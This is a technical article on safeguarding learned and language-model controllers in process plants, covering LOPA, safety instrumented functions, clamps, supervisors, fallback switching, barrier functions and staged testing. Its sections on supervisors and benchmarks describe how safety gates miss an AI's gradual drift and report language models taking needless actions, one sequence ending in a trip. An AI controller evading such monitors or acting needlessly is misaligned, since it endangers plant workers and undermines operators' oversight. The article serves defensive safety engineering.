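In LOPA, analysts consider one cause and one consequence at a time. They multiply the frequency of the cause by the probability that each protection layer fails, and compare the result with a target. According to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), the result is accurate to about an order of magnitude if the analysts follow the rules. Bridges and Dowell were among the method's originators.

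The team first has to settle the consequence. Bridges and colleagues would not expect a vessel to rupture catastrophically below three or four times its maximum allowable pressure. Gas from the absorber could take the drum to about seven times its design pressure, so the team should assume that it bursts. Suppose the company accepts this no more than 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years:

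| | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous control failures per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Chance that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bursts per year without the SIF | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Target per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Required PFD of the SIF | 0.1 | 0.001 |

For the second column, we assume that the learned controller fails ten times as often as the conventional one and that the alarm uses the controller's level sensor. Each assumption makes the requirement ten times stricter. The absorber's existing SIF has a PFD of 0.005, which is well below the limit for the conventional controller but five times the limit for the learned one.

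A PFD of 0.001 leaves very little room for human error. It allows less than nine hours of undetected downtime a year, so a technician who leaves the function in bypass for one 12-hour shift exceeds the limit for the whole year. Bridges and colleagues criticize SIL calculations for usually leaving out such mistakes, and say that a function rated SIL 3 on paper may perform at SIL 1 in practice.

### The limit on claims for control systems

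The conventional controller's rate of 0.1 dangerous failures a year comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, which sets the limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a basic process control system (BPCS). That is 0.088 a year, which most companies round to 0.1.

Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis, explains the reasoning in the company's podcast. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is also where SIL 1 begins for a function that works continuously, so anyone who claims a lower failure rate is claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design, operate and test it as one. Marszal thinks the limit is pessimistic for hardware, since a plant with 100 loops would have about ten failures a year. But staff can often change an ordinary loop, or leave it in manual, without a formal review, and the figure allows for the resulting mistakes.

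The clause sets 0.1 as the most favourable figure that analysts may assume, but not every controller qualifies for it. Industry can defend 0.1 for conventional loops because it has decades of experience with them, and most of their failures come from the sensor or the valve. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* notes that the logic fails far less often than either. A learned controller usually keeps the same sensor and valve but replaces the logic, which was the most dependable part. Its assumed failure rate should therefore be higher than 0.1 unless the developer can show that the policy handles sensor faults that would cause a conventional loop to fail.

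The figure of one failure a year is only an assumption, and a real estimate would have to come from testing and operation. Teams can also get a wrong figure by adding up assumed rates. If they list ten ways for the policy to go wrong and enter each at 0.1 a year, the total is one a year, even though they have no evidence about the policy.

### When the alarm shares a sensor

The alarm gets zero credit because LOPA's strictest rule is that the layers must be independent. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used at all if they are not, and that analysts then need an event tree or a fault tree to follow each combination of failures separately.

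An event tree for the absorber gives a less strict requirement. Suppose the learned controller fails once a year on average, with 0.05 failures a year caused by faults in the shared level sensor and 0.95 by bad decisions based on correct readings. The sensor faults also keep the alarm silent. The alarm still works when the controller makes a bad decision, but the operator misses one in ten. That lets 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 failures a year past the alarm, so the SIF needs a PFD of about 0.007 or lower. The existing function meets this requirement with a PFD of 0.005.

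Giving the alarm its own sensor would relax the requirement only a little further, to 0.01, whereas it made a difference of five and a half times in the earlier calculation for the conventional controller. The shared sensor matters less for the learned controller because most of the risk now comes from bad decisions. This result depends on the operator having time to respond, which may not be the case if the policy suddenly opens the valve fully.

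A separate sensor may not make the alarm fully independent. For two control loops to count as separate layers, Bridges and colleagues require separate sensors, input and output cards, processors and final elements such as valves. An operator who responds to the alarm by closing the same drain valve cannot help if that valve has seized. The standard also allows at most two BPCS items in one scenario, as Kenexis explains in another episode. If the learned controller is the cause, only one other BPCS item can be credited, so the alarm and a software limit on the valve could not both count.

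The relief valve deserves the same scrutiny. Many relief valves have isolation valves beside them, and somebody can leave one closed, as most likely happened at Freeport. Bridges and colleagues report that plants found such valves wrongly closed 1 to 4 per cent of the time, even when they were tagged to stay open. They would assume a PFD of 0.1 for a relief valve with isolation valves until an audit or a better design justifies a lower figure. With 0.1 instead of 0.01, the required PFD for the SIF in the LOPA table falls to 0.01 for the conventional controller and 0.0001 for the learned one, a level few process plants would try to achieve.

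### More than one demand a year

Under HSE guidance, the design should account for the rates and types of control system failures that can raise the demand rate on a safety system. The demand rate can also change how engineers measure the safety function. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) classes a SIF that acts only on demand as low-demand at up to one demand a year and high-demand above that. With no credit for the alarm, the learned controller alone produces exactly one demand a year. A solvent pump trip also drains the absorber, and one trip every ten years would bring the total to 1.1 demands a year and move the function into high-demand mode.

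LOPA multiplies the demand rate by the PFD, which stops working when demands are frequent. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a simple function without spare devices:

H = λ(1 − exp(−DT/2))

H is how often a demand meets a failed function, λ is the function's rate of dangerous failures, D is the demand rate and T is the time between proof tests. When D is small, H is close to D × λT/2, which is the demand rate times the PFD. When D is large, H approaches λ, because accidents cannot happen more often than the function fails. The absorber's SIF has a PFD of 0.005 with yearly tests, so λ is 0.01 a year:

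| Demands per year | Demand rate × PFD | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The simple multiplication therefore overstates the danger and usually leads to an unnecessarily expensive safety function. In an oil and gas project that King describes, a safety function on a flare drum had about 22 demands a year. Multiplication gave a requirement of SIL 2, but SIL 1 was enough.

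High-demand mode can still be costly. Suppose the learned controller causes ten demands a year. To meet the target with the relief valve at 0.01, the SIF must fail dangerously no more than 0.001 times a year, or about 10⁻⁷ times per hour. This is at the strict end of SIL 2, and the existing function fails ten times too often. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, a SIL 2 function must also tolerate a failed device in high-demand mode, though not in low-demand mode. The plant might therefore have to install a second level sensor and a second shutdown valve because of a change to its ordinary control system.

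Engineers disagree on whether the PFD is useful above one demand a year. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, IEC 61511 permits either measure in high-demand mode but gives no guidance on choosing between them. In their flare example, using the PFD at 20 demands a year would require about 36 proof tests a year, which would be impractical and wear out the equipment. They suggest counting successful responses to real demands as part of the testing. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* also treats demands as tests, and argues that a corrected PFD can be used in both modes.

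The absorber avoids the problem if the alarm works as the event tree assumes. The learned controller then causes about 0.15 demands a year on the SIF, which stays in low-demand mode with its single valve. The plant therefore has a strong reason to prevent the controller from draining the vessel faster than an operator can respond.

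## Limiting what the controller can do

Engineers can stop a learned controller from draining the absorber too fast without understanding how the controller makes decisions. They put a simpler safeguard between the controller and the process, such as a limit on the valve's opening or a program that takes over when the liquid level gets low. The safety case can then rest mainly on the safeguard, which people can specify and test.

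Training a controller to respect constraints is a weak substitute for limiting what it can do. Engineers can penalise a policy for breaking a constraint during training. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that standard methods of this kind mostly satisfy constraints on average, whereas plants typically need them to hold at every time step.

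### Four strategies for software that can fail

Markussen and colleagues describe four strategies for managing the risk from faulty software, with or without AI:

| Strategy | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control function | A separate system keeps a drilling rig's ballast under control | Nobody notices the fault in time, or nobody can run the backup by hand in those conditions |
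| Independent safety function | The SIS closes the shutdown valve on low level | Its sensors do not measure the dangerous state, or it acts too slowly |
| Operational restrictions | Nobody may stand near a crane while it lifts | The harm reaches beyond the restricted area |
| High-integrity control | Flight control software | The developer cannot show that the software itself is reliable enough |

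An independent safety function is the easiest to defend, provided that its own sensors measure everything that defines the safe operating envelope. They can measure low level in the absorber, but may not measure hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas. Suppose the plant has only one gas analyser, which the policy also uses as an input, and the policy slows the solvent pump to save power. If the analyser sticks at a low reading, no other instrument measures the hydrogen sulphide, so a person has to infer the danger and press a button. Markussen and colleagues call for a detailed risk analysis in such cases, covering how a person could notice each dangerous condition without an alarm and whether there would be time to act. Even then, the standards recommend crediting the person with no more than a tenfold risk reduction.

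A second analyser with an automatic trip may be the better solution, so a plant that adds a learned controller may also have to extend its safety system. According to Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, a lack of independent detection is likely to limit where companies can safely introduce AI.

Independence applies to hardware as well. Markussen and colleagues do not count the button that turns off the policy as an independent barrier if the button runs on the same computer as the policy.

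### Limits on position and speed

The simplest restriction is a clamp, a fixed limit that a small program applies to every output. For the absorber, suppose that solvent flows in at 3 cubic metres a minute and that the drain valve passes 7 when wide open, which gives the net loss of 4 used earlier. If flow is proportional to opening, the valve balances the inflow at 43 per cent. (All figures for the absorber are again illustrative.)

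Engineers might limit the valve to 60 per cent open and its opening speed to 1 percentage point a second. If the valve is at 43 per cent and the policy's output jumps to 95, the first limit cuts this to 60, and the valve takes 17 seconds to get there. The speed limit should apply only to opening, because a limit on closing would slow a correction. If the policy changes setpoints instead, engineers might similarly keep the level target between 14 and 22 cubic metres.

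At 60 per cent the net loss is 1.2 cubic metres a minute, which gives the operator seven and a half minutes between the alarm at 12 cubic metres and the trip at 3, instead of two and a quarter. But if the solvent pump stops at this valve position, the absorber loses 4.2 cubic metres a minute and the time falls to about two minutes. Whether a valve position is safe therefore depends on what the rest of the plant is doing.

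Tightening the clamp to 45 per cent would leave the policy little to optimise, because it could barely drain more than the normal inflow. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can make a learned component behave like the limiter itself, leaving no reason to use the component. Such limits are also usually unsuitable where the process responds to its controls with a delay.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that rule-based limits constrained the learned controller on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, but the limits' values are not public.

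### A safety function that depended on the old controller

An existing SIF can be too slow for a new controller even if it works perfectly. Take a smaller absorber, where the SIS trips at a level of 20 per cent and the shutdown valve is fully shut 20 seconds later. To be cautious, assume that solvent keeps draining at the full rate until then:

| Rate of fall, per cent per second | Lost while the valve closes | Left in the vessel |
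|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 20% | Nothing |
| 1.5 | 30% | Nothing after 13 seconds |

Suppose the old controller moved the drain valve so slowly that the level never fell faster than 0.5 per cent a second. The SIF worked only because the old controller was slow. If a learned controller can make the level fall at 1.5 per cent a second, gas reaches the drain nearly seven seconds before the shutdown valve closes. A proof test would not reveal this, since the shutdown valve still closes in the specified 20 seconds. The PFD does not change either.

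If the original designer assumed that the drain valve could fail wide open, as a careful designer would, the new controller may make no difference. An assessor should therefore compare the rate of fall assumed in the safety requirements specification with the fastest fall that the valve and pipes allow.

If the SIF is too slow, the plant could raise the trip point to 40 per cent, which again leaves 10 per cent in the vessel but brings the trip closer to normal operation. It could instead fit a shutdown valve that closes in under seven seconds, or a smaller drain valve that cannot pass so much solvent. A software speed limit would be cheaper, but the SIF would then depend on it, so the limit would have to meet the same standard as the rest of the SIF, which ordinary control software does not.

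### Why a supervisor needs the plant's state

A supervisor is a program that checks each proposed action before it reaches the plant. Unlike a fixed clamp, it can base its check on the current level, flows and valve positions. A study of chat interfaces for industrial controllers shows why the check needs this information.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested whether language models could decide when to allow a typed command. For example, "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable if the light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear, and unacceptable if somebody is blocking the beam. The test had 15 pairs of cases like this, drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined the same command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and a model scored only if it got both right.

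They gave four models the command alone, then added the safety rules, and then added the machine's state:

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The three successes without the state came from random variation between runs. Without the state, the two halves of a pair are identical inputs, so no model can reliably tell them apart. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this failure. Of the full set of 50 cases, 33 were unsafe, so the Mistral model that denied everything scored 66 per cent and the one that allowed everything scored 34 per cent, although neither distinguished any pair.

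Taukoor and colleagues also tried two commercial-style content filters that received only the text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of the 49 harmless commands.

The test was small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and nobody ran the commands on a machine. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the state. A plain program that applied the rules necessarily got every pair right, because the same rules defined the correct answers. Still, it shows that a supervisor for such commands does not have to be a language model. Taukoor and colleagues recommend translating the command into a proposed change, reading the machine's state from a validated source, checking every applicable rule, and only then allowing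 or denying the change. The state must also not change between the check and the action in a way that makes the decision wrong.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a proposed framework for judging industrial advice from language models, points out that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend an action that is unauthorised, breaks a procedure or is physically inadequate. Its tests treat these as separate conditions, so a strong result on one cannot make up for failing another.

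### Checking an action by simulation

A supervisor can also simulate what an action would do. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model propose new purity targets for a simulated 40-stage distillation column every five minutes. A rule-based gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes under those targets and checked the result against nine constraints. If the simulation violated any constraint, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

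Without the gate, the model sometimes used each worsening purity as its new target as the column drifted. This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point after the feed flow rose by 20 per cent. At that operating point, the gate cut the accumulated purity error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77.

The gate did not detect the start of the drift, because each early proposal was safe for the next 30 minutes and the danger came from the sequence. By the time the gate began blocking proposals, the last accepted targets had drifted too, so blocking limited the damage but did not return the column to the correct targets. The gate even blocked an attempt by the model to return to them, because the move was infeasible in simulation. A one-line change to the model's instructions removed the drift in all ten runs.

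In the main trial, 534 of the gate's 590 blocks occurred because the normal purity target was exactly on a safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases the gate blocked the normal target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point it stopped all 50 runs at the first decision because it rejected the plant's own specification and had no earlier target to use. Engineers designing such a gate need to leave a gap between targets and limits and provide a safe default for the first decision.

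The test also favoured the gate, because the gate's simulator was an exact copy of the simulated column. A simulator of a real absorber would contain errors, and if the policy had also trained on that simulator, the policy and the gate would share those errors.

How much credit a safety case can claim for a supervisor depends on how the supervisor is built. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, argue that a sufficiently independent monitor lets engineers treat the learned component as non-safety-related. The monitor must then meet the SIL that the component would otherwise have needed. A supervisor written as ordinary control software can still prevent many trips, but the safety case can claim only the limited credit allowed for a BPCS.

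### Switching to a conventional controller

When a controller's action is blocked, something else must control the plant. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, a monitor switches to the simpler controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection as a complement to testing, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible.

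The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) proposes using the learned action only if the backup could recover from the state that would follow, and otherwise using the backup immediately. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, each step leads to another recoverable state, so the plant never leaves the safe region. The proof assumes that the model of the plant is correct and that the monitor receives the full state.

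Suppose the absorber's monitor checks every 10 seconds and the drain valve closes at 1 percentage point a second. If the valve is wide open, the absorber loses 0.7 cubic metres before the next check and another 1.9 while the valve closes to 43 per cent. The monitor must switch at 5.6 cubic metres or above to avoid the trip at 3. If the solvent pump might stop at the same moment, the valve has to close completely, which raises the loss to 7 cubic metres, and the monitor has to switch at 10. The margin depends on which disturbances the designers include.

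The system switches to the backup controller more often if the margin is larger or the proof covers only a small region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a Simplex system can give the learned controller only as much freedom as the backup's certified region allows. They used several backup controllers to enlarge that region for mobile robots.

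### Handing over without a jolt

The conventional controller needs to start from the valve's present position. A common level controller calculates

valve opening = K(L − L*) + I

where L is the level, L* is the target, K sets how strongly the valve responds, and I is a stored correction that grows while an error persists. Suppose K is 2 per cent per cubic metre, the level is 18, the target is 20 and the learned controller has the valve at 45 per cent. If I is still 60 from the last time the conventional controller ran, its output is 56, and the valve jumps by 11 percentage points at the handover. To avoid this, the standby controller continually resets I so that its output matches the actual valve position. Here I becomes 49 and the valve does not move.

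The same method can be dangerous in an emergency. If the learned controller has opened the valve fully and the level has fallen to 6, matching that position sets I to 128. The conventional controller then starts with the valve wide open and closes it only as fast as I declines. The fallback should move the valve at once to a safe preset position and resume normal control from there. The level target also needs checking. Some control systems make it follow the measured level while a loop is on standby, in which case the fallback would hold the absorber at 6.

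*Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) notes that switching between two controllers can make a process unstable even if each is stable alone. A plant can reduce this risk by switching less often, for which it can keep the conventional controller active until the level has been steady for, say, 30 minutes and an operator has agreed to switch back.

Some plants have no automatic controller to switch to. At the Yokkaichi column, the fallback was manual control. An engineer might be able to prove that a simple control loop will recover the column from a given state, but nobody can prove that a person will.

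Engineers can also decide before start-up not to let a policy take control. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that approves a policy, rejects it, or abstains and leaves a conventional controller in charge. In simulations of a paper mill and a standard chemical plant benchmark, 4.4 per cent of the policies it approved were unsafe by the study's criteria, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. At that rate, the plant's other protection would still have to guard against about one approved policy in 23.

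### Control barrier functions

Switching takes all control away from the learned controller. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction that gets stronger as the process approaches a limit. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. They then require

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the control action u, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the condition as

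∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here f is what the process does by itself and g is the effect of the control. A safety filter chooses the action closest to the learned controller's proposal from among those that satisfy this inequality.

For the absorber, suppose the level should stay above 5 cubic metres, so h = L − 5, and take α(h) = 0.1h. Since the level changes by inflow minus outflow, the condition becomes

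outflow ≤ inflow + 0.1(L − 5)

If the policy tries to open the valve fully, the filter reduces the opening as follows:

| Level, cubic metres | Limit with the solvent pump running | Limit with the pump stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 21% |
| 12 | 53% | 10% |
| 7 | 46% | 3% |
| 5 | 43% | 0% |

Unlike the fixed clamp, the filter accounts for a stopped pump. In theory the level approaches 5 but never falls below it, so the SIS never has to act.

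The calculation is easy once engineers have a suitable h. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the main difficulty is finding one that works with the limited control action available. For example, if the pump stops at a level of 5.5, the filter immediately commands the valve to nearly close, but a valve that moves 1 percentage point a second takes about 43 seconds to get there. By then the level is about 4.4, which is still above the trip, but the guarantee has failed because h left out the valve's speed.

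Limits can also conflict. If the drum below the absorber is nearly full, it may be able to take only 1 cubic metre a minute while 3 are entering the absorber. If the absorber is nearly full as well, no drain valve position protects both vessels. The filter would have to slow the solvent pump too, which might let hydrogen sulphide through. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives ways to check in advance, for linear systems, whether there will always be a control action that satisfies all the limits. A plant needs a defined response, such as a shutdown, for cases where there isn't one.

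The filter depends on its measurements as well. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that errors in the estimated state can weaken the guarantee, so that the system is only guaranteed to stay within a region larger than the intended safe one. If the level sensor reads 2 cubic metres too high, the filter holds the absorber at 3 cubic metres, the trip level, instead of 5. If the sensor sticks, the filter offers no protection against a falling level, and the separate SIS sensor has to detect it.

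Jäger and colleagues add that safety filters can cause chattering, rapid back-and-forth corrections that would wear out a valve. TR 5469 suggests combining the methods by using the barrier function as a detector. When the process gets too close to the edge of the safe region, the detector triggers a switch to a conventional controller that brings the process back.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

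A monitor can also check whether the learned controller is receiving inputs unlike those in its training. Checking each input against its own range is usually too crude. For example, if high gas flow always came with high solvent flow in training, high gas flow with low solvent flow might be new to the controller even though both readings are in range.

The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of how unusual a combination is, takes the correlation into account. For two readings that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, its square is

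d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If two readings have a correlation of 0.9 and both are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, the distance is 1.5. If one is 1.5 standard deviations above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, and the monitor could hand control to the conventional controller.

ISO/IEC also describes monitors that check a model's outputs or internal signals. It warns that a model's own confidence is a poor guide without careful calibration, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. If the monitor is also a trained model, its developers have to justify how independent it is of the model it checks. These checks have to work within seconds, unlike monitoring for slow drift, which runs over weeks or months.

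Another pattern in TR 5469 is to run several models and compare or combine their answers. Suppose three networks each miss one dangerous event in 100, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority misses about three events in 10,000. If half of each network's misses come from a gap in shared training data, all three miss those events together, and the majority misses about 51 in 10,000.

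If a network has learned something wrong, identical copies of it will share the error and offer no more protection than one network. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults common to every copy are the main concern and using different designs is the established defence. ISO/IEC lists ways to make models differ, including separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors. For the absorber, a second kind of level sensor would probably help more than a second network using the same reading.

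### A detector that can only add trips

A learned detector could help protect the absorber if it can trigger additional trips but never block one. The shutdown valve closes if either the conventional trip or the detector signals it to. If both signals were required, a detector error could disable the existing protection.

The earlier SIF has a PFD of 0.005, of which 0.0039 comes from the valve. A detector that catches half of the events missed by the sensor and the conventional logic would lower the PFD only to about 0.0045, because it cannot help if the valve is stuck. A detector with a veto that wrongly blocks one trip in 100 would raise the PFD to about 0.015. One-way authority therefore limits the harm a detector can do, but its benefit can also be small.

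The wiring should enforce the restriction. The detector should have one output, which can only request a trip, and no means of resetting the SIS, bypassing a function or changing a trip point. If the detector stops working, the conventional trip should keep working unchanged and an alarm should alert the staff.

One-way authority does not prevent needless trips. A detector that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year, so one false trip per million decisions would shut the plant down about 32 times a year. Each shutdown brings the hazards of a restart. Limiting false trips to one in ten years requires an error rate of about three per billion decisions. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 years of operation without a false trip.

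Requiring several alarm decisions in a row before a trip prevents only some false trips, because the readings barely change from one second to the next and an error often persists. Five consecutive false alarms would almost never happen if errors were independent, but if half of the false alarms last longer than five seconds, 16 trips a year remain. The delay also uses up process safety time. In the smaller absorber, a level falling at 1.5 per cent a second drops another 7.5 per cent in those five seconds.

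A false alarm would be much less disruptive if the detector switched the drain valve to the conventional controller instead of tripping the plant. The absorber would lose some efficiency for half an hour, and the SIS would still act if the level kept falling.

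## Testing a learned controller before it acts

Clamps, supervisors and the SIS limit the harm that a learned controller can do, but the plant's risk still depends on how often they have to act. The hazard analysis of the absorber assumed that the learned controller would fail dangerously once a year. Tests can supply some evidence for that rate, and engineers can run most of them before the controller moves a valve.

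The usual approach is to increase the controller's authority in steps. Selvam, Raja and colleagues (2026), in *Process safety in the era of AI*, propose a sequence from shadow operation to advice and then to controlled execution. The table adds the tests that come before the plant is involved. The criteria are illustrations for the absorber:

| Stage | Start when | Finish when | Failures it can reveal |
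|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | The hazard analysis lists the dangerous situations | Each situation has enough records, and engineers have explained the suspect ones | Missing situations, stuck sensors recorded as normal |
| Simulator | The simulator reproduces recorded plant responses within a stated error | The policy causes no trip in a fixed set of disturbances, even with altered simulator settings | Bad rewards, dangerous sequences of moves |
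| Fault injection | The policy has passed with healthy sensors | Every single fault and selected pairs lead to safe control or a handover | Dependence on one sensor, failed handovers |
| Shadow mode | The policy is fixed and has a read-only connection | Engineers have explained every large disagreement with the existing controller | Wrong units, late or missing inputs |
| Advice only | Operators know the policy's limits and may reject its advice | Engineers have reviewed every rejection | Impractical advice |
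| Limited control | The clamps, fallback and SIS have passed tests on the plant | The policy has handled a set number of real disturbances as the simulator predicted | Oscillation, wrong assumptions about valves |
| Full control | An independent reviewer has accepted the evidence so far | No final exit, but a return to limited control if the SIS acts more often than assumed | Rare events, slow changes in the plant |

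### Data checks

A policy trained entirely on a simulator still depends on plant records, because engineers use them to build and tune the simulator. ISO/IEC gives four criteria for test data, all tied to the hazard analysis. The data should include every dangerous scenario, cover the reasonable variations of each, and be large and diverse enough. The model's results should stay stable when its inputs vary slightly. For gas blow-by, the team would look for records of pump trips, foaming solvent and stuck level sensors, and check whether the pump trips happened at both high and low gas flow.

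High overall accuracy is not enough to meet these criteria. If a test set covers 100,000 minutes and the level is below the alarm in only 100 of them, a model that is wrong in all 100 can be 99.9 per cent accurate.

Holding back whole weeks of records is a harder test than holding back minutes picked at random. Almost every randomly picked minute has a near-identical neighbour in the training data, so the model can do well by memorising that data. The most recent weeks are especially useful, since Himmel and colleagues warn that old records may no longer represent a plant after modifications, fouling or ageing.

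### How simulator errors get into the policy

A simulator lets engineers try events that would be too dangerous on the plant, but training can build the simulator's mistakes into the policy. Suppose the absorber's controller is rewarded for keeping the solvent level low and penalised for alarms. If the solvent pump stops, the drain valve has to close from 43 per cent open. The simulated valve closes at 5 percentage points a second, so the absorber loses only 0.2 cubic metres of solvent in that time. The policy therefore learns to hold 12.3 cubic metres, just enough to stay above the alarm at 12 if the pump stops.

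The real valve moves 1 percentage point a second, so the absorber loses 1.1 cubic metres and every pump trip takes the level down to 11.2, which sets off the alarm. A conventional controller that holds the level at 20 would have had ample margin for the same error. Optimisation tends to use up spare margin, so a learned controller may need a more accurate simulator than the controller it replaces.

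More tests on the same simulator would not reveal that its valve speed is wrong. Engineers could instead measure the real valve's speed, train the policy on a range of valve speeds, or test it on a simulator that another team built. ISO/IEC recommends assessing whether a simulator suits its purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, has correct code and reproduces real measurements. Matching measurements from normal operation is not enough, because a simulator with the wrong valve speed can still reproduce a steady level perfectly.

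Jang and colleagues measured how much less reliable simulator evidence becomes as conditions depart from those assumed. The unsafe share of the policies their procedure approved rose from the 4.4 per cent mentioned earlier to 7.2 per cent when conditions differed by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent. Repeatedly recalibrating the procedure reduced the last figure to 9.2 per cent. All of these conditions were simulated, so a real plant might differ in ways that none of them covered.

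In test reports, "SIL" can mean either "safety integrity level" or "software in the loop", a test in which the actual control software runs against a simulated plant. A supplier that reports a successful SIL test may mean the second.

### Recent experiments on simulated plants

Much of the published evidence comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column, and it is unstable without control. Material flows back from the later units to the reactor, so a change in one unit can disturb the others hours later.

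Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, gave language models authority over this plant's setpoints. The models could also turn on control loops that engineers had designed in advance, or start prepared procedures such as a production cut. They could not move valves directly. The 13 test scenarios included changes in feed composition, the loss of a feed, cooling disturbances and new production targets. Alhazmi ran each one three times for 48 simulated hours. In five of the scenarios the right decision was to do nothing:

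| Supervisor or controller | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with needless action, out of 15 | Average product, cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control loops only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Fixed alarm-response rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

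The language models diagnosed faults much better than the fixed rules. They also prevented nearly all the trips that occurred with the basic loops, but full conventional control prevented all of them and made more product. An assessor who reads that a learned controller outperformed conventional control should therefore ask how much of the plant's normal control was switched on.

One of the trips began with a disturbance that the basic loops can handle alone. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions between hours 4 and 9.6. Before each action, a simulation of the next six hours found it acceptable. The simulation had the advantage of starting from the plant's exact state, which no real plant can provide. Together, the actions set off a slow swing in the vessel levels, and the stripping column tripped on low level at hour 16.5, almost seven hours after the last action. A test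 therefore has to cover whole sequences of actions and continue until the slowest part of the process has settled.

Counting only trips can also hide poor control. Alhazmi compared the conventional controllers with the fixed rules, without any language models, in a larger set of 64 scenarios, each run three times. The rules kept the plant running in 191 of 192 runs, compared with 189 for full conventional control. But the rules violated constraints for an average of 39 time steps per run, compared with three under full conventional control, and intervened needlessly in 78 of 135 runs.

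In the same scenarios, a preset fallback that cut production by 25 per cent kept the plant running in every test that involved the loss of a feed, but in only 9 per cent of those with a change in feed composition. Engineers should therefore test the fallback against the full list of disturbances too, because an action that is safe for one may be useless for another.

Jang and colleagues subjected policies to all 21 of the benchmark's standard disturbances, along with sensor noise and sticking valves. They called a policy unsafe if it scored too low in more than 5 per cent of scenarios. The score combined constraint violations, performance in the worst cases and recovery time. Averaged over this benchmark and a simulated paper mill, the share of approved controllers that turned out to be unsafe was:

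| Method | Unsafe share |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 29.4% |
| PID control | 22.3% |
| Model predictive control (MPC) | 18.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with constraints (CPO) | 12.8% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% |
| Jang and colleagues' approval procedure | 4.4% |

The procedure concentrates its tests near the boundary between passing and failing, where another test is most likely to change the decision. It then adds a safety margin to the predicted risk, based on how much it underestimated the risk of about 500 other policies. In theory, this keeps the chance of approving an unsafe policy at or below 10 per cent. This assumes that the new policy resembles those 500 and that the disturbances at the plant will be those specified in advance. An approved policy that meets the criterion may still fail in one scenario in 20, so the result cannot be used as a dangerous failure rate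 in a layer of protection analysis.

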